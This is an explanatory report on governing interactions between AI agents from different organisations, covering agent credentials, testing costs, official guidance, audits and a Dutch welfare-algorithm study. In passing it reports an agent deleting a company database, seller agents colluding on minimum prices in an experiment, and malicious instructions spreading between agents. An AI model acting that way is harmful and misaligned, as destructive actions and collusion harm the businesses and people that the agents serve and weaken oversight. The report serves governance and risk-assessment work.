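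Competitors may object to sharing records that reveal how they treat their customers, but there is some evidence that they can share less and still benefit. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. However, banks have a shared interest in stopping fraud, and travel companies may be less willing to help one another find overpayments.

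Without a platform, the problem is worse. A traveller's agent could approach the three companies under three different names. Even with perfect records, the companies might have no way to tell that they had dealt with the same agent. This concern is realistic, because on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner.

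The travel firm can give its own agents credentials that others can check, and it can refuse to pay an agent that has none, but it cannot make other people's agents carry them. Reid and colleagues point out that websites once had a similar problem. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, solved it by issuing certificates to any website that wanted one, and secure web connections became nearly universal. No widely trusted issuer does this for agents, and no standards body has taken on creating one. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central authority. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

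### No authority, high costs and missing data

The lack of authority over open networks is a serious objection, because voluntary standards do the least to restrain the people most likely to cause trouble. One reply is that many agents depend on services whose operators can impose conditions. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to make purchases, and lets the shop and banks involved recognise that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Card networks have power over agents that make purchases, but not over agents that only fill in complaint forms.

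Stopping some failures would also require many operators to act at once. If a faulty tool spread through several public registries, each operator could remove it from its own registry, but nobody could halt its use everywhere. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who stopped a shared service in an emergency might not be legally protected from claims by businesses that lost money as a result.

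Cost is a problem even where someone has authority. Suppose 20 companies each have one agent on a shared platform and want to test all 190 pairs. If each agent has three versions, there are nine combinations for each pair, or 1,710 in all. Running each combination 100 times at $2 a run would cost $342,000 for 171,000 runs, and would still not test any three agents together.

Reid and colleagues accept that such tests can become prohibitively expensive. They propose matching the controls to the possible harm, so the companies might test only the combinations that could commit large sums. Some useful controls are cheap. In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text, and the booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office. It books a business-class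 seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would see that they were empty and ask for the missing details.

Risk assessors usually want a full list of what a system will do before they approve it, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage, or are approved only after the organisation narrows their tasks. Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit each plan for approval, or that an organisation could trust it with more over time, as it would an apprentice, although an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for its mistakes.

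Any such judgement needs data on past failures, and little is available. Public incident databases contain mostly dramatic cases, such as Replit's agent deleting a database. Companies discover subtler failures internally and tend not to disclose them, to protect their reputations. The rules of a shared platform can require participants to report incidents to one another, but in an open network companies share reports only if they agree to.

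### Official guidance on agents

Governments and public bodies had begun to publish advice on agents before the Australian report. The table compares three sets of guidance with an EU code for companies that develop AI models.

| Guidance | Who would act | What it covers on interaction | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) | Organisations that develop or deploy agents | Unpredictable outcomes and knock-on effects when agents work together | No |
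| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from Australia and its Five Eyes partners | Organisations that adopt agents | Emergent behaviour and cascading failures | No |
| *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (February 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley | Organisations that manage risks from agents | Malicious instructions that spread between agents | No |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models | Collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems | Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding |

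Singapore's regulator advises organisations to give each agent an identity, a responsible person and only the permissions it needs. It also recommends that a human approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything outside limits the user has set, and that organisations check after release that the agents still work as expected. The travel firm could take all these sensible precautions and still overspend, because an $80 credit is small, ordinary and within the agent's permissions.

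The guidance from Australia and its partners comes from cybersecurity agencies in five intelligence-sharing countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies treat failures that spread between AI agents as a key challenge for wider adoption. Reid and colleagues still list this guidance and Singapore's as resources on single-agent governance, which an organisation should have in place before it turns to interactions.

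University researchers wrote the Berkeley profile, which has no official status. They compare malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent to a computer virus that changes as it spreads. They advise organisations to verify every request for access and not to assume that any other agent or user is trustworthy. This advice is useful against an attacker, but it would not help the travel firm, whose agents all made honest payments.

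#### The EU code of practice

The EU code covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks or people losing control of AI. The developer assesses its model before release, sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and must keep assessing and reducing the risks afterwards. The evidence includes tests of the model and information about how people use it. Developers of these models have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, and following it is one way to show that they are meeting those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined.

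The code lists a tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. Anthropic's experiment in which competing sellers agreed on minimum prices is an example of evidence a developer could collect. On the organisational side, signatories commit to assigning clear responsibility for risks and promoting a healthy risk culture.

The code's unit of assessment is still one developer's model, so two developers could each follow the code carefully without ever testing their models together. The code is also not meant for losses like the empty tank or the $240 payment, which are far too small to count as systemic.

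#### A proposal to divide the work

Researchers, companies and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and proposed a clearer division of work on the risks of agents interacting. An agent's developer would set the rules for passing on tasks and work out how errors could spread or accumulate. The organisation that deploys the agents would test them together. Companies that share models or tools would design some safety controls jointly.

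The proposal is not binding, and the participants described work on interactions as less mature than older security practices such as limiting permissions. Some controls are already in use, however. Anthropic limits how many agents can run at once in a session of its managed service and how far they can delegate tasks. These limits reduce the number of possible interactions, but a firm still has to find out whether the remaining ones are safe.

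### Assessing the system around the model

Dobbe, who previously applied Leveson's lessons to AI, wants official bodies to change what they assess. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first full *International AI Safety Report*. The report, written by 96 experts from many countries, defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this describes the reliability of a model, whereas safety depends on the people, procedures and equipment around it.

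A system can be safe even when one of its parts is unreliable. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive updated measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

Dobbe would therefore start the assessment with the setting in which people use the system. The assessor decides which harms to prevent there, then works out what preventing them requires of the staff, the procedures and finally the model. A laboratory test of the model would not be enough, because it leaves out the people and procedures around the model.

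The proposal is non-binding advice, though Dobbe hoped to influence the EU code while experts were still drafting it. The drafters had divided technical and organisational measures between separate working groups, which Dobbe thought would obscure how the two affect each other. Dobbe also doubted that product standards could make up for this. They concentrate on technical measures, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had found that the technology industry dominated the European bodies that write them. A company that helps write a standard may find it easy to comply on paper.

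A general-purpose model has far more uses than its developer could ever assess. Dobbe accepts this and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Where safety is critical, it may be better to use a simpler system that engineers can analyse. That advice is reasonable for a machine that controls insulin doses, but less practical for a travel firm whose agents have to understand complaints in ordinary language. The firm could instead assess its own use of the model, if the developer shares what it knows about the model's weaknesses. Dobbe warns against leaving this assessment to ordinary users, who can't be expected to spot a fault that the developer could have foreseen.

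#### Auditing the organisation

Participants in the Singapore meeting also called for more research on assessing AI companies themselves. Such an audit would examine how a company handles risk as well as what its models can do. For example, if staff find a model behaving alarmingly, the danger depends partly on whether managers act quickly or play the problem down. The auditor would also check whether safeguards would still work if someone made a mistake, an employee turned hostile or a component failed.

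Such audits were still uncommon in 2026. Here too, a company can produce an impressive procedure that nobody follows. An auditor could check for this by running a drill. At the travel firm, the supervisor might report a mock case that had reached $240, and the auditor would measure how long the report took to reach someone who could change the limits.

A drill may also reveal that nobody is responsible for a task. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied systems methods to AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that some of the duties in them had no named owner. The developers may have assigned those duties internally, but an outsider cannot tell. Naming an owner takes very little effort, and an auditor can check that the role is real by asking what the owner has recently changed or stopped.

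Companies often resist outside audits to protect trade secrets. Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving an auditor the detailed operating data and the public a summary. The travel firm, for instance, could show an auditor every case that exceeded the limit, how long each took to resolve and who dealt with it. It would publish only the number of cases and whether the problem was getting worse.

The EU code already includes a similar arrangement. Developers send full reports to the AI Office and, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, publish summaries without sensitive details. The arrangement depends heavily on whoever reads the full reports. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to approve a flattering summary, and the public cannot check it. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the auditor or occasionally repeating an audit.

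Secrecy is also a problem when outsiders want to test a model. Researchers have proposed "double-blind" tests, in which the evaluator cannot copy the model and the company cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. The participants in Singapore considered this technically possible, though much of the engineering remains. Rivals can also cooperate more directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint evaluation exercise. Testing how two companies' agents behave together would require both companies to give up a little more control.

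### Mapping a public system with outsiders

An audit by experts can still miss what a system is like for the people it affects. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried to include some of that experience in a study of a Dutch city. They chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, from the city's public register, which listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired. Avola applies written legal rules and is not an AI agent, but its effects depend on how caseworkers use it and whether applicants can challenge the result.

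The eight participants were city staff, people from civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. They answered surveys, gave interviews and drew maps of the system in workshops. The researchers then used the maps for an STPA, the hazard analysis based on control and feedback. The assessment took place after the city had started using the tool, and its evidence came from the register and the participants' experience.

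The register included the data that Avola uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain. The participants still helped to identify hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, such as residents being unable to contest a wrongful decision or the system's performance deteriorating. This suggests that a published description is a poor substitute for talking to people who know how a system works in practice. But it does not show whether an experienced analyst could have found the same hazards by interviewing the city's staff.

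Half of the participants worked for the city, and none were welfare applicants. Ombudsmen see many cases and know how to get a decision changed, and consulting them instead of applicants spares applicants the work of studying technical documents. De Troya and colleagues recognise that registers can otherwise further burden citizens, and they cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which concluded it was unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform. But applicants may know about problems that never reach an ombudsman, such as a form so confusing that people give up.

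de Troya and colleagues cite research that finds a register useful, even if it is partly a box-ticking exercise, because it pushes officials to list their algorithms, identify the risks and check that safeguards exist. For AI agents, a register would be more useful if each entry also named the other systems the agent exchanges information with. A city could then see when two agents were using each other's assessments of the same person, as in the welfare scenario where separate judgements gradually turn into a social score.

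The maps do not oblige the city to change anything, so what happens next depends on who takes part. The city council appoints the ombudsman to supervise the city administration, which has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society organisations have no such authority and must rely on research and public pressure.
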